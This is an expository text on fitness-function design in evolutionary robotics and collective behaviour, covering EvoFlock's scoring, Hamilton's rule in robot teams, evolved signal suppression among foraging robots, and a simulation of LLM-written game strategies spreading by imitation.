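Most designers have several goals and must combine them into one number. The hybrid function multiplied two scores, and *EvoFlock* (Reynolds, 2026) multiplies three.

In Reynolds's 1987 flocking simulation, each bird, or "boid", follows three steering rules. Such a model has many settings, and changing one usually means changing others to compensate. EvoFlock evolves these settings and keeps the flocking program itself fixed. The genome is a list of 15 numbers, including how strongly a boid steers for each reason, how far away a neighbour can be and still count, and how long before a predicted crash the boid should turn.

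In each test, 200 boids fly for 500 time steps through a space cluttered with obstacles, for a total of 100,000 "boid-steps". The spacing score is 1 when a boid's nearest neighbour is between two and four body diameters away, and falls gradually to 0 on either side of that range. The speed score is 1 between 19 and 21 metres per second and also decreases gradually outside that range. Both scores are averaged over all boid-steps. The avoidance score is the fraction of boid-steps without a collision, raised to the 500th power.

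| Collisions per 100,000 boid-steps | Collision-free fraction | Avoidance score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95 |

The exponent makes the score rise more than a hundredfold when collisions fall from 1,000 to ten. Without it, the same change would add one percentage point, less than a slight improvement in spacing would add. A flock with 100 collisions still keeps 61% of its score, so Reynolds overstates the effect a little in writing that it effectively rejects settings that cause more than a handful of collisions.

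Multiplying the scores rather than averaging them matters most when a flock does one thing very badly. Suppose a flock hovers motionless with perfect spacing and no collisions, so it scores 1 for spacing, 1 for avoidance and 0 for speed. An early, clumsy flock that flies at nearly the right speed might score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The hovering flock wins by 0.67 to 0.5 if the designer averages the scores, but loses if the designer multiplies them. Reynolds raises each score slightly so that its minimum is 0.01, because a single zero would make the product zero whatever the other two scores were. The hovering flock then gets 0.01 and the clumsy one about 0.08.

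Evolution does find flocks that hover. Before Reynolds included speed in the score, the search had what he calls an "annoyingly large" tendency to settle on flocks that didn't move. In *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) scored ten simulated robots on a weighted sum of how far the group travelled and how closely it kept together. With equal weights, evolution tended to get stuck on robots that huddled and went nowhere. Some runs still ended that way when travel carried 80% of the weight.

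They tried a product on a single robot in a looping maze, though not on the flock, using a classic early fitness function. At each moment, it multiplies a score for fast, straight driving by a score for distance from the walls, then averages these products over time. A robot that spends half its time driving fast and straight right against a wall (1 and 0) and half standing still in the open (0 and 1) scores 0. The same robot would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the designer averaged each score before multiplying, as Reynolds does.

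The product did what it was supposed to do, but the robots still failed to get round the maze. They drove fast, kept clear of the walls, and turned sharply on the spot whenever they met one, always in the same direction. They therefore didn't have to work out which way to turn, but they got trapped in one part of the circuit, and every evolved controller covered less than 20% of it. The function had no term for progress through the maze, so this was an ordinary proxy failure. Trianni and López-Ibáñez got better results by scoring the two objectives separately and using a selection method that keeps a spread of candidates, including those that do well on one score at the expense of the other. Many of the resulting robots followed a wall, which was slower but took them round much more of the maze.

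### Did alignment emerge?

In EvoFlock, the boids ended up flying in parallel although no score measured their headings. Reynolds calls this surprising and says keeping the right spacing appears to cause the alignment.

There is a good geometrical reason for this. Two boids flying at 20 metres per second on headings that differ by 10° separate at up to 2 × 20 × sin 5° ≈ 3.5 metres per second. The acceptable band for spacing is two metres wide, so they can cross it in about 0.6 seconds, while a test lasts nearly 17 seconds. Unless other boids keep replacing lost neighbours, a flock can hold its spacing at that speed only by flying in roughly the same direction. This argument depends on the speed score, because hovering boids can keep their spacing while facing in any direction.

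But the flocking program already contained an alignment rule. Three of the 15 evolved numbers set the rule's strength, range and angle of view. The strength starts at a random value between 0 and 100, so nearly every flock in the first population had some tendency to align before any selection. Evolution had to keep and tune that tendency, which is much easier than producing it from scratch.

EvoFlock supports the claim that a designer can get alignment without *rewarding* it, but does not test whether alignment arises from spacing without being *built in*. A simple test would be to fix the strength of the alignment rule at zero, evolve the other 14 numbers, and measure how parallel the flock becomes. Reynolds reports no such run. Under the 1999 emergence test, an observer who had read the program would have less reason to be surprised by alignment, because it is already part of the local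 description.

*Evolving flocking in embodied agents* (Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the second claim. Its simulated robots had two wheels and a neural network with random initial weights and no flocking rules. Ramos and colleagues evolved the robots under three fitness functions, with 30 runs of each, and tested the best controller from each set of runs in 400 trials. All three functions penalised collisions and rewarded the group for leaving its starting area.

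The first fitness function also rewarded each robot for staying close to its neighbours and matching their average heading. The second scored the whole swarm on its common heading and on whether it remained a single group. The third was the second without the heading term. On an alignment scale where 1 means all robots face the same way, the best controllers scored 0.90, 0.97 and 0.96, respectively. The number of separate groups at the end averaged 1.42, 1.19 and 1.10. Dropping the heading reward hardly changed alignment, and the flock was, if anything, more compact.

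Even here, the designers had given each robot a sensor, one of five, that reported its heading relative to the average heading of its neighbours. The network still had to evolve a use for that reading, but it did not have to work out headings from a series of distances. Studies of agents that learn by trial and error during their lifetimes have found similar results, and some share this limitation. In *Learning to flock through reinforcement* (Durve, 2019), agents penalised for losing neighbours learned to align with them. *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (Brambati, Celani and colleagues, 2025) penalised agents for being too far from neighbours or too close, much like Reynolds's spacing score, and the agents came to rely heavily on alignment. But they had only two responses to choose from, alignment and attraction.

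These results make it quite likely that alignment is a good way for moving agents to stay together, and that agents will evolve or learn it when it is easy to discover. It is still unclear how often they would discover it without either a rule or a sensor for it.

### How much to specify

Designers can build a lot or a little of their knowledge of the solution into a fitness function. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) contrasts "behavioural" functions, which reward reflexes such as turning when the front sensors detect something, with functions that measure only how much of the task the robot has completed. The second kind requires less knowledge of the solution and leaves the robot freer to find its own. *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics* (Hamann and Divband Soorati, 2015) points out that prior knowledge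 can make a controller easier to evolve but makes experiments harder to compare.

A designer may add the wrong rewards to a fitness function. Ramos and colleagues' first function rewarded robots for following the three boids rules. These rules work well for guiding an individual bird, but they were too local to define success for a swarm. A swarm can split into two tidy flocks and still satisfy the rules around every robot, and the best controller's swarms split in almost half of the trials. EvoFlock's spacing score has the same weakness because it depends only on each agent's nearest neighbour. When Reynolds took settings evolved among obstacles and ran them in open space, small groups flew off in different directions and never met again. The walls and obstacles had been helping to keep the flock together.

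Adding a term to a fitness function can also correct unwanted behaviour. EvoFlock's three scores together unintentionally favoured very straight flight. To fix motion that someone might find "too smooth", Reynolds added a fourth score, which takes off 20% for flying perfectly straight and nothing once the average curvature reaches 0.1. This took about an hour of programming and a few two-hour runs to find suitable numbers.

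Kaiser and Hamann could vary how much they specified in their grid world by fixing some of the agents' predictions in advance. With all 14 predictions free, lines formed in 25% of runs on the 20 × 20 grid. When they fixed four predictions, so that an agent always predicted neighbours in the two cells ahead and the two behind, lines formed in 90% of runs. They also tripled the mutation rate for these runs, so the fixed predictions may not account for the whole increase. On the more crowded 15 × 15 grid, fixing the same four predictions raised the share of runs with lines only from 20% to 36%, and most of the other runs produced clumps, which also put neighbours in front and behind. When they fixed all 14, every run on both grids produced lines, so density no longer affected whether lines formed.

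A fitness function that specifies very little may also give selection no differences to act on. In another experiment by Trianni and López-Ibáñez, six robots had to switch off 18 lights, and a light went out only when enough robots stood near it at once. The score was the fraction of lights switched off. When a light needed two robots, evolution usually began to make progress after a while. When it needed three, most runs stayed at or near zero, because random controllers almost never brought three robots together and selection had no successes to favour. Trianni and López-Ibáñez then added a second, separate score for how many lights each robot visited, and every run produced a workable strategy. They chose visits because they had already worked out that each robot would otherwise stop at the first light it found and wait there for partners that were waiting at other lights.

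## Rewarding individuals, relatives or groups

The six robots in the light-switching task shared one score. A designer can also score each robot separately. In both cases, the designer must decide whose genomes the program copies after a good trial. That decision can turn cooperation into indifference or deception, even if the robots, the arena and the available points stay the same.

The *level of selection* is the unit that the program scores and copies. Under individual selection, the program ranks every robot in the population and copies the best ones, whichever groups they came from. Under group selection, it totals or averages the scores within each group and copies robots from the best groups, including robots that contributed nothing.

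*Relatedness*, written *r*, is how much more genetically alike group members are than agents drawn at random from the population. Suppose 10% of a population of robots carries a certain gene. If a carrier's groupmates are its clones, they all carry the gene too, and *r* is 1. If the program picks the groupmates at random, each has a 10% chance of carrying the gene, and *r* is 0. At *r* = 0.5, the chance is halfway between, at 55%. The baseline is the population average because helping random robots benefits carriers and non-carriers in their existing proportions, so it doesn't make the gene more common.

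### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help others at its own expense. The condition is

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the fitness that the helper loses, *b* is the fitness that the recipients gain, and *r* is the relatedness between them. A gene for helping can spread through the recipients' offspring as well as the helper's, but only to the extent that the recipients are more likely than average to carry it. If help costs the helper 1 unit and gives a groupmate 3, selection favours it when *r* exceeds 1/3. When *r* is 0, no benefit is large enough.

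Floreano and Keller distinguish *altruism*, which lowers the helper's own fitness, from *cooperation*, which raises the fitness of both parties. Neither term implies a motive, so a robot with a dozen neurons can be altruistic if its connection weights make it push the right object.

### Small tokens and large tokens

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, evolved teams of ten tiny wheeled robots that pushed tokens to a white wall in a simulated arena half a metre square. They compared teams of clones with teams of unrelated robots, and selected either individuals or whole teams for each type, which made four combinations. They did 20 runs of 300 generations for every combination and task, with 100 teams in each population.

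One robot could push a small token, and only that robot earned a point for it. A large token needed at least two robots, and each of the ten team members earned a point for it, including those that had not touched it.

Floreano and Keller report that cooperation evolved in all 20 runs when the arena contained only large tokens. It evolved even among unrelated robots, because robots pushing a large token gave up no points they could have earned elsewhere. Every member of a team always had the same score, so selecting the best individuals was nearly equivalent to selecting the best teams, and the two methods' results did not differ significantly.

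The conflict appeared when the arena held six small tokens and four large ones. A robot that ignored the large tokens still got a point whenever its teammates delivered one, and it could collect small tokens for itself in the meantime. Unrelated robots under individual selection specialised in the small tokens and delivered very few large ones. Clonal teams mainly went for the large tokens under either level of selection, and unrelated robots also favoured them when the program selected whole teams.

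### Where the balance tips

Some invented numbers show how relatedness can reverse the better choice. Suppose that a robot's effort on small tokens succeeds with probability 0.6, and the same effort on large tokens succeeds with probability 0.2. Small tokens then bring in 0.6 points on average, all for the robot itself. Large tokens bring in 0.2 for the robot and 0.2 for each of its nine teammates, whose gains count in proportion to *r*. Large tokens therefore pay when

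0.2 × (1 + 9*r*) > 0.6

which holds when *r* exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The cost *c* is the 0.4 points that the robot gives up, the benefit *b* is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, and 0.4 / 1.8 ≈ 0.22. Among unrelated robots, the large tokens are worth only 0.2 against 0.6. Among clones they are worth 2.0.

The calculation assumes that tokens never run out, that robots don't get in each other's way, and that every extra point adds equally to a genome's chance of being copied. It also fixes the chance of success at 0.2, which is the least realistic assumption. Pushing a large token takes two robots, so the chance of success depends on how many teammates are also trying. In a random team where few robots push large tokens, a mutant that tries will usually push alone. In a clonal team, a new mutation appears in all ten robots at once, so the mutant always has partners.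 Relatedness therefore makes cooperation easier to start as well as more rewarding.

Waibel and colleagues could not locate such a threshold because they tested only the two extremes, *r* = 0 and *r* = 1. The same laboratory later tested the rule quantitatively in robots, with costs and benefits that the experimenters set.

### The drawback of selecting whole teams

Selecting whole teams seems to be an easy way to get unrelated robots to cooperate. A small token adds one point to the team's total and a large token adds ten, so one large token is worth more than all six small ones. With the numbers above, the comparison is 0.6 against 2.0, the same as for clones.

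Yet in the arena with both kinds of token, unrelated teams under team selection scored no better overall than unrelated teams under individual selection, and significantly worse than clones. The unrelated teams under team selection had switched to the more valuable tokens but had not become good at delivering them. Even when the arena contained only small tokens, which required no cooperation, team selection on unrelated robots gave the worst results of the four combinations.

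Waibel and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between a genome's quality and its chance of being copied. When the program copies random members of the best teams, a useless robot with nine good teammates is as likely to be copied as they are, while an excellent robot in a poor team leaves no descendants. Clonal teams avoid this problem because all members share one genome, so the team's score measures that genome's quality.

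Clonal teams scored higher partly because of advantages other than altruism. When only large tokens were available, with no small ones to collect instead, the best clonal teams scored up to 70% more than unrelated ones. Waibel and colleagues then tested every genome the same amount and rewarded only the two robots that moved a token, with five points each. Unrelated robots under individual selection then outscored those under team selection but still scored lower than the clones, possibly because an unrelated robot has to coordinate with nine different partners, who are replaced by nine new ones in the next generation. The type of token the robots collected is the clearest evidence for Hamilton's logic, since a general difficulty with coordination would not explain why unrelated teams favoured large tokens under one level of selection and small ones under the other.

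The amount of testing mattered because 100 clonal teams contain only 100 different genomes, whereas 100 unrelated teams contain 1,000. In the small-token task, unrelated robots under individual selection did best, but their lead disappeared once Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of genomes and the number of tests for each. This suggests that the lead did not come from variety within the teams.

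Most of the earlier work they surveyed used clonal teams and selected whole teams, and researchers rarely discussed the level of selection explicitly. That combination removes the conflict of interest before the run begins. A designer who gets cooperation this way may credit the fitness function and be surprised when the same function produces agents that hoard tokens in a mixed population.

Designers cannot always use clones. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) discusses robots that keep learning after deployment by passing controllers to their neighbours. Keeping those controllers identical would require a central coordinator, which such a swarm lacks. In principle, the designer could reward each robot for what it adds to the group's result, but measuring this in general means comparing the performance of every possible subset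 of the swarm, of which there are 1,024 for ten robots and more than a million for twenty.

Cazenille and colleagues warn that even the slightest mismatch between individual and group interests can lower the group's performance. The mismatch matters only when it changes which behaviour earns an individual the most. In the example above, if effort on small tokens succeeded only 15% of the time, unrelated robots would do better with the large ones at 20%, and the mismatch would be harmless.

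### Lights near food and poison

A robot that pushes small tokens merely fails to help its teammates. When the robots can also signal, the same conflict of interest can leave the group worse off than it would be without signals.

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues put ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source near opposite corners. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second on the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second on the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light, which the others could see from anywhere. Using the light did not itself lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, since only eight of the ten robots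 could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

The fitness function had no term for blue light, and the first genomes were random, so the light had no meaning at the start. Floreano and colleagues tested clonal and unrelated colonies under both individual and colony selection, as in the token experiment, and did 20 runs of 500 generations for each combination. The program copied the best 20% of all robots under individual selection and robots from the best 20% of colonies under colony selection. In a control condition, they disabled the blue lights.

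| Colony | Level of selection | Where the robots signalled | Foraging compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Individual | Near food in some runs, near poison in others | Better |
| Unrelated | Colony | Near food in some runs, near poison in others | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual | Away from food | Worse |

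Among clones under colony selection, the response evolved together with the signal. Robots were attracted to blue light in all 12 runs where it marked food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Marking food worked better, with an average score of about 260, against 197 for marking poison. A robot can keep its light on for as long as it feeds, and the light stays visible when other robots crowd round and hide the red glow. But no population switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have done worse.

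Hamilton's rule gives no reason for the level of selection to matter among clones. It didn't matter in the token experiment, but it did here. Clones under colony selection lit up 82% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18% under individual selection. The individually selected clones also foraged less well with the lights disabled, so signalling can't be the whole explanation. Floreano and colleagues attribute the differences in that control to how efficiently each method selects. Clones in the same colony differ in score only by luck, so a program that copies the top individuals will copy some lucky members of mediocre colonies, while averaging a colony's scores reduces the effect of luck. The token program used a gentler rule, in which a genome's chance of being copied was proportional to its score. That may explain why the results differ, although Waibel and colleagues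 also tried copying only the best 30% and still found no difference.

The surprising result came from unrelated robots under individual selection. Their lights came on mostly when they were far from the food, and they foraged worse than robots with no lights. In 17 of the 20 runs they were still attracted to the light, although one would expect them to evolve to ignore or avoid it.

### How the light became misleading

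Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this combination generation by generation. In one version of the experiment, they forced every robot to flash at random, with its light on half the time. Robots soon evolved to find the food and stay there, and within a few generations their lights made the area around it brighter than the rest of the arena. From about the tenth generation, robots were reliably attracted to blue, because the flashing had become a useful cue to the food even though no robot controlled it.

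Mitri and colleagues measured how useful the cue was. They divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them from the brightest blue to the dimmest, and counted how often the food lay in each. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four proportions, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

which is largest, at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The information in the light is then

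I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39

and runs from 0, when the light is useless, to 1, when the food always lies in the quarter with the same rank. (The food could always lie in the dimmest quarter and I would still be 1, so the index has to be read together with the robots' attraction to the light.)

When the robots' genomes controlled the light, the information it gave about the food's location rose to a peak of about 0.12 in generation 16. That is the value if the food lay in the brightest quarter half the time, in each of the next two a fifth of the time, and in the dimmest a tenth of the time. This weak cue was enough to bring competitors to the food. A robot that kept its light off while feeding attracted fewer of them, so its genome did better. The information then fell steeply until generation 46, and after generation 52 robots lit up less at the food than anywhere else.

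Floreano and colleagues called this strategy deceptive, while the later study describes it as suppressing information. The second description fits better because random light first revealed the food, robots evolved to follow the light, and selection then favoured robots that stopped providing this cue. No genome had to produce a false message from scratch. The robots had evolved to follow a cue that was useful at generation 16, and some of that attraction remained after the cue became much less useful.

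However, the light never became completely uninformative. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues argue that as the light becomes less informative, robots pay less attention to it, so a robot that shines beside the food attracts fewer rivals and loses less. In their account, selection against shining weakens until it only balances the new mutations that bring it back.

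The evidence for this is moderate. Selection against shining near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. Mitri and colleagues also made mutation and crossover a hundred times rarer from generation 250 onwards. Robots at the food then had their lights on 8% of the time instead of 12%, which suggests that mutation had been maintaining some of the shining. Their lights still conveyed as much information, though, because the robots also got better at foraging and packed more densely round the food, and a large enough crowd is visible even when most of its robots are dark.

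### Groups between strangers and clones

All these experiments used either clones or strangers. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) also tested intermediate levels of relatedness, using only individual selection. Each group had eight robots, with space for six at the food. A group with seven clones and one outsider has 8 × 7 = 56 ways to pair a signaller with a receiver, and in 7 × 6 = 42 of them the two are clones of each other, so its relatedness is 42/56 = 0.75. Other mixtures gave 0.25 and 0.54, and the experiment also included 0 and 1, with 30 runs at each value.

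Signals became more reliable as relatedness increased, and foraging improved along with them, up to a relatedness of 0.75, with no significant further gain between 0.75 and 1. When Mitri and colleagues made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on foraging. The advantage of related groups therefore depended on seeing each other's signals, rather than on clones simply being easier to evolve, as they were in the large-token task.

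The total amount of light the robots emitted did not vary significantly with relatedness. Populations that emitted more light foraged worse when the robots were unrelated and much better when they were clones. Counting flashes would therefore have revealed very little about whether communication had evolved. The useful measurement was what the receivers saw and whether it pointed to the food.

### Language-model strategies that spread by imitation

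The selfish condition in the robot experiments, with unrelated agents and individual selection, resembles a market in which strangers copy whatever seems to work for others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 such users, each with an AI assistant that played games for them.

They asked three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to devise a strategy for each game and then translate it into code. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "Selfish" one. This produced 9,216 programs. A user's genome was the choice of model and attitude, and the user's assistant ran a program drawn at random from those matching that choice.

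Each game lasted 20 rounds, and in every round each player either cooperated or didn't. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all players, contributors or not.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players contribute one, and nothing if fewer do.
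- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows. If everyone harvests with restraint the stock never shrinks, but if everyone harvests intensively in the first round it is gone for good.

After playing four games in random groups, each user compared payoffs with one other random user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

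Payoffs ran from 0 to 1 and β was 1, so a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and one whose payoff was 0.2 higher about 55% of the time. Occasional random changes served as mutation. For each game, Willis and colleagues did 100 runs of 2,000 generations with groups of four and another 100 with groups of 64. In the table, a welfare of 0% is the worst total the players could have produced, and 100% is the best.

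| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude took over in every game and welfare collapsed. The 23% in the collective risk game also counts as a collapse, because 64 players who never contributed would score about 24%. In groups of four, the Collective attitude persisted in the public goods and common pool games, but not in the collective risk game. Contributions beyond the halfway mark are wasted in that game, and Collective strategies tended to over-contribute, so a Selfish user among them could keep the unit and still get the reward.

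### Why small groups let group success matter

Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely explanation. If half the users are Collective, a random group of four consists entirely of Collective users one time in 16. In the public goods game, such a group can earn two units per player per round, while a group of non-contributors earns one. Other users then copy its members. A random group of 64 is entirely Collective about once in 18 quintillion draws. The Collective share typically differs from the average by 25 percentage points in a group of four, but by only about six in a group of 64. Large groups are therefore much alike, and the visible differences in payoff are within each group, where free-riders earn more than contributors.

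This explanation can't be complete, because random grouping makes the players unrelated, so a contributor's groupmates are on average no more cooperative than a free-rider's. If every player either always contributed or never did, free-riders would earn more at both group sizes, but their advantage would be larger in the larger group. A player who contributes one unit gets back 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four but only 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64, so free-riding gains 0.5 units a round in the small group and 0.97 in the large one.

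The strategies also respond to each other. One typical Collective program from Claude always contributes if at least half of the other players contributed in the previous round, and becomes less likely to contribute as that share falls below half. In a group of four, each player is one of the three whose choices any other player responds to, so one contribution can lead the others to contribute, but in a group of 64 each player is one of 63, and one contribution has almost no effect.

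As a check, Willis and colleagues had users play 16 games per generation instead of four. Averaging over more games should dilute the benefit of landing in a lucky group, but the Collective shares in groups of four hardly changed, at 40%, 19% and 54%. The researchers reasonably read this as a sign that the results are stable. It also suggests that lucky groupings mattered less than the smaller loss of payoff from contributing in small groups and those groups' quicker responses.

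Users were also not very selective about whom they copied. With no selection at all, the Collective share would average 50%, so at 40% and 56% imitation had done the attitude little harm but had not strongly favoured it. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, so that users copied success more consistently, the Collective share in groups of four fell to 18% in the public goods game and 12% in the common pool game. The simulated users also had no brand loyalty and could switch freely, and their assistants could not communicate or recognise one another. Willis and colleagues therefore offer the results as a guide to risks rather than a forecast.

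In the common pool game with groups of four, stronger imitation reduced the Collective share to 12%, but welfare rose slightly, from 91% to 94%. By then 87% of users had Gemini with the Selfish attitude, and in small groups Gemini's "selfish" programs harvested little enough to sustain the stock.

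## What agents can sense

The robots that evolved to drive one way round a looping maze had eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. Floreano and Keller report that the best robots in all three populations drove with the six-sensor side in front. Robots that started out driving the other way were more likely to run into corners, so the program copied fewer of them.

The sensors are also the reason the robots settled at about half their top speed. Each sensor supplied a new reading only every 300 milliseconds, so between readings a robot drove on old information. At 10 centimetres a second it would cover three centimetres before the next reading, and at half that speed, one and a half. The best robots got no faster in another 100 generations. When the experimenters raised the speed artificially, the robots collided frequently because they detected walls too late. The same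 lopsided sensors later affected how evolved prey robots fled from predators.

### Situations that look the same

A controller can respond only to differences that its sensors register. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, describe an agent's sensing with an *observation function*, O(s, i). Here s is the complete state of the simulated world, i is one agent, and the function returns what that agent receives. A controller without memory chooses its action from O(s, i) alone. If

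O(s, i) = O(s′, i)

then the agent responds in the same way to s and s′, even if it ought to turn left in one and right in the other. The two situations are *indistinguishable* for that agent. (Some controllers, including those of Bejjani and colleagues, pick actions at random. The probabilities are then the same in both situations.)

An agent senses only the parts of s that its observation function returns. In the simplest version of Bejjani and colleagues' simulation, the function returns the agent's age, health, the resources it carries and the resources in its grid cell. It leaves out the agent's position, the direction it is facing, the contents of the next cell and everything that happened earlier. If the sensors stay fixed, selection can change how a controller uses its readings but can't add a missing one.

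Evolution can still find ways to avoid the cost of confusing two situations. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) works through a small case. An agent starts in either a red or a green state, with equal chances, and in each state it can go left or right. Going right from red leads to one blue state, and going left from green leads to another. In the first blue state, left pays 3 and right pays 1. In the second, left costs 4 and right pays 1. The agent senses only the colour, so it must respond to both blue states in the same way. It can avoid blue by going right from green, which pays 0.75. (The loss of 4 and the payment of 0.75 follow from the averages that the paper reports.)

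| Behaviour | Reward from red | Reward from green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enter blue, then go right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Always enter blue, then go left | 3 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Enter blue only from red, then go left | 3 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| With a sensor that separates the two blues | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |

The paper compares evolution with Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns from experience what each action is worth in each situation it observes. Q-learning averaged the two blue states together, so left appeared to be worth −0.5 and right 1, and it settled on the first behaviour in the table. The evolutionary algorithm scored whole trials, and 80% of its population consistently reached the third behaviour. The evolved agents still couldn't tell the two blue states apart, but selection had removed those that went left in the one where left was penalised. An observer who could see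 both states might find it odd that an agent gives up 1 unit to take 0.75.

An agent that remembered the colour of its starting state could close the remaining gap by going left in blue after red and right in blue after green, which averages 2.0. Movement can also help. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, argues that agents with no internal state can solve fairly complex tasks because their movements partly determine what they sense next. They can seek out positions where the readings are unambiguous. A designer therefore can't tell from the observation function alone how much the ambiguity will matter.

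Memory can even replace sensing, as long as the environment doesn't change. Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, evolved agents to get through mazes. Their normal agents had four sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. The controllers had memory because the network's intermediate units also received their own previous values. Herel and colleagues then removed all the sensors. In a second version, they gave the blind agents only a counter as a clock.

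| Maze | Generations with sensors | With only a counter | With no input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 12 | 38 | 96 |
| Hard | 153 | 597 | 1,155 |

The blind agents reached the goal by memorising a sequence of moves. Herel and colleagues write that these agents fail completely from a slightly different starting point, but they give no figures for this and no success rate for the blind agents. Scoring agents on whether they reach the goal from one fixed start doesn't show whether they navigate or repeat a route, so the designer would have to move the start to find out.

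### A world with no fitness function

Bejjani and colleagues didn't score their agents, so selection depended only on which ones left more offspring. Their world is a grid of land and water cells, and agents need water, energy and "biomass", the material that makes up their bodies. An agent that has collected enough can copy itself, with small random changes to its network weights. Agents die of old age, shortages or attacks, and whatever they were carrying stays in the cell where they died.

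The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents, each with its own memoryless network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers. A run lasted two million time steps unless the population died out first. All the agents sensed their own condition and the resources in their own cell. Some also had a compass that indicated which of four directions they faced, and others had both a compass and vision of the 7 × 7 block of cells around them.

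In the "Beach" world, which has water along one side and dry land beyond it, the agents without a compass gradually destroyed their own food supply. In a typical run on a 256-by-256 grid, every agent that started on land was dead by step 5,000, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally an agent from the water wandered onto the beach, couldn't find its way back and died there. Water flows downhill, but biomass stays where it is, so each death permanently removed some of the material for future bodies from the water. By step 50,000 the amount of uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled. By step 125,000 almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died at around step 185,000.

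Dead agents had left a large supply of food on the beach for any agent that could collect it and get back to the water. Some agents with a compass evolved to do this. In a matching run, they began foraging trips around step 150,000, had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and survived to the end.

The agents may not have needed memory to make a round trip, because they could sense how much water they were carrying. A controller could send an agent inland when its water was high and back when it was low, using the compass to choose the direction both times. Bejjani and colleagues don't describe the evolved networks in enough detail to show whether their agents did this.

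They call these trips "mining", and count one when the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They did four runs at each of five sizes, with and without a compass. The table counts the individual runs.

| Cells a side | Agents at the start | Compass: foraged inland | Compass: died out | No compass: foraged inland | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
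| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Inland foraging evolved in 17 of the 20 runs with a compass and in one of the 20 without. Four populations without a compass survived, all in the largest world. The others died out within 90,000 steps in the 128-cell worlds, 185,000 in the 256-cell worlds, and about 1.1 million in the 512-cell worlds. The four may have survived only because two million steps were too few for the water in the largest world to lose its biomass.

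### How much a direction is worth

Simple arithmetic shows why one extra reading could matter so much. Suppose an agent can move only back and forth between the water and a wall 100 cells from it, and starts 20 cells from the water. An agent that senses which way the water lies needs 20 steps to reach it. An agent that doesn't might move at random, with an equal chance of going either way at each step.

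Number the cells from the wall, so that the wall is at 0, the agent at 80 and the water at 100. Let sᵢ be the average number of steps needed to get from cell i to cell i + 1. Half the time, one step does it. Otherwise the agent falls back to cell i − 1, and has to return to i before trying again:

sᵢ = 1 + ½(sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ), so sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + 2

The agent can move only one way at the wall, so s₀ = 1 and sᵢ = 2i + 1, a result *random walk* also derives. Summing sᵢ over cells 80 to 99 gives 100² − 80² = 3,600 steps, 180 times the directed agent's 20.

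A few walks that wander far inland raise this average, and about half of all walkers would arrive within 880 steps. That is still too slow for an agent with a limited supply of water. An agent that could survive for 200 steps would get back about 16% of the time.

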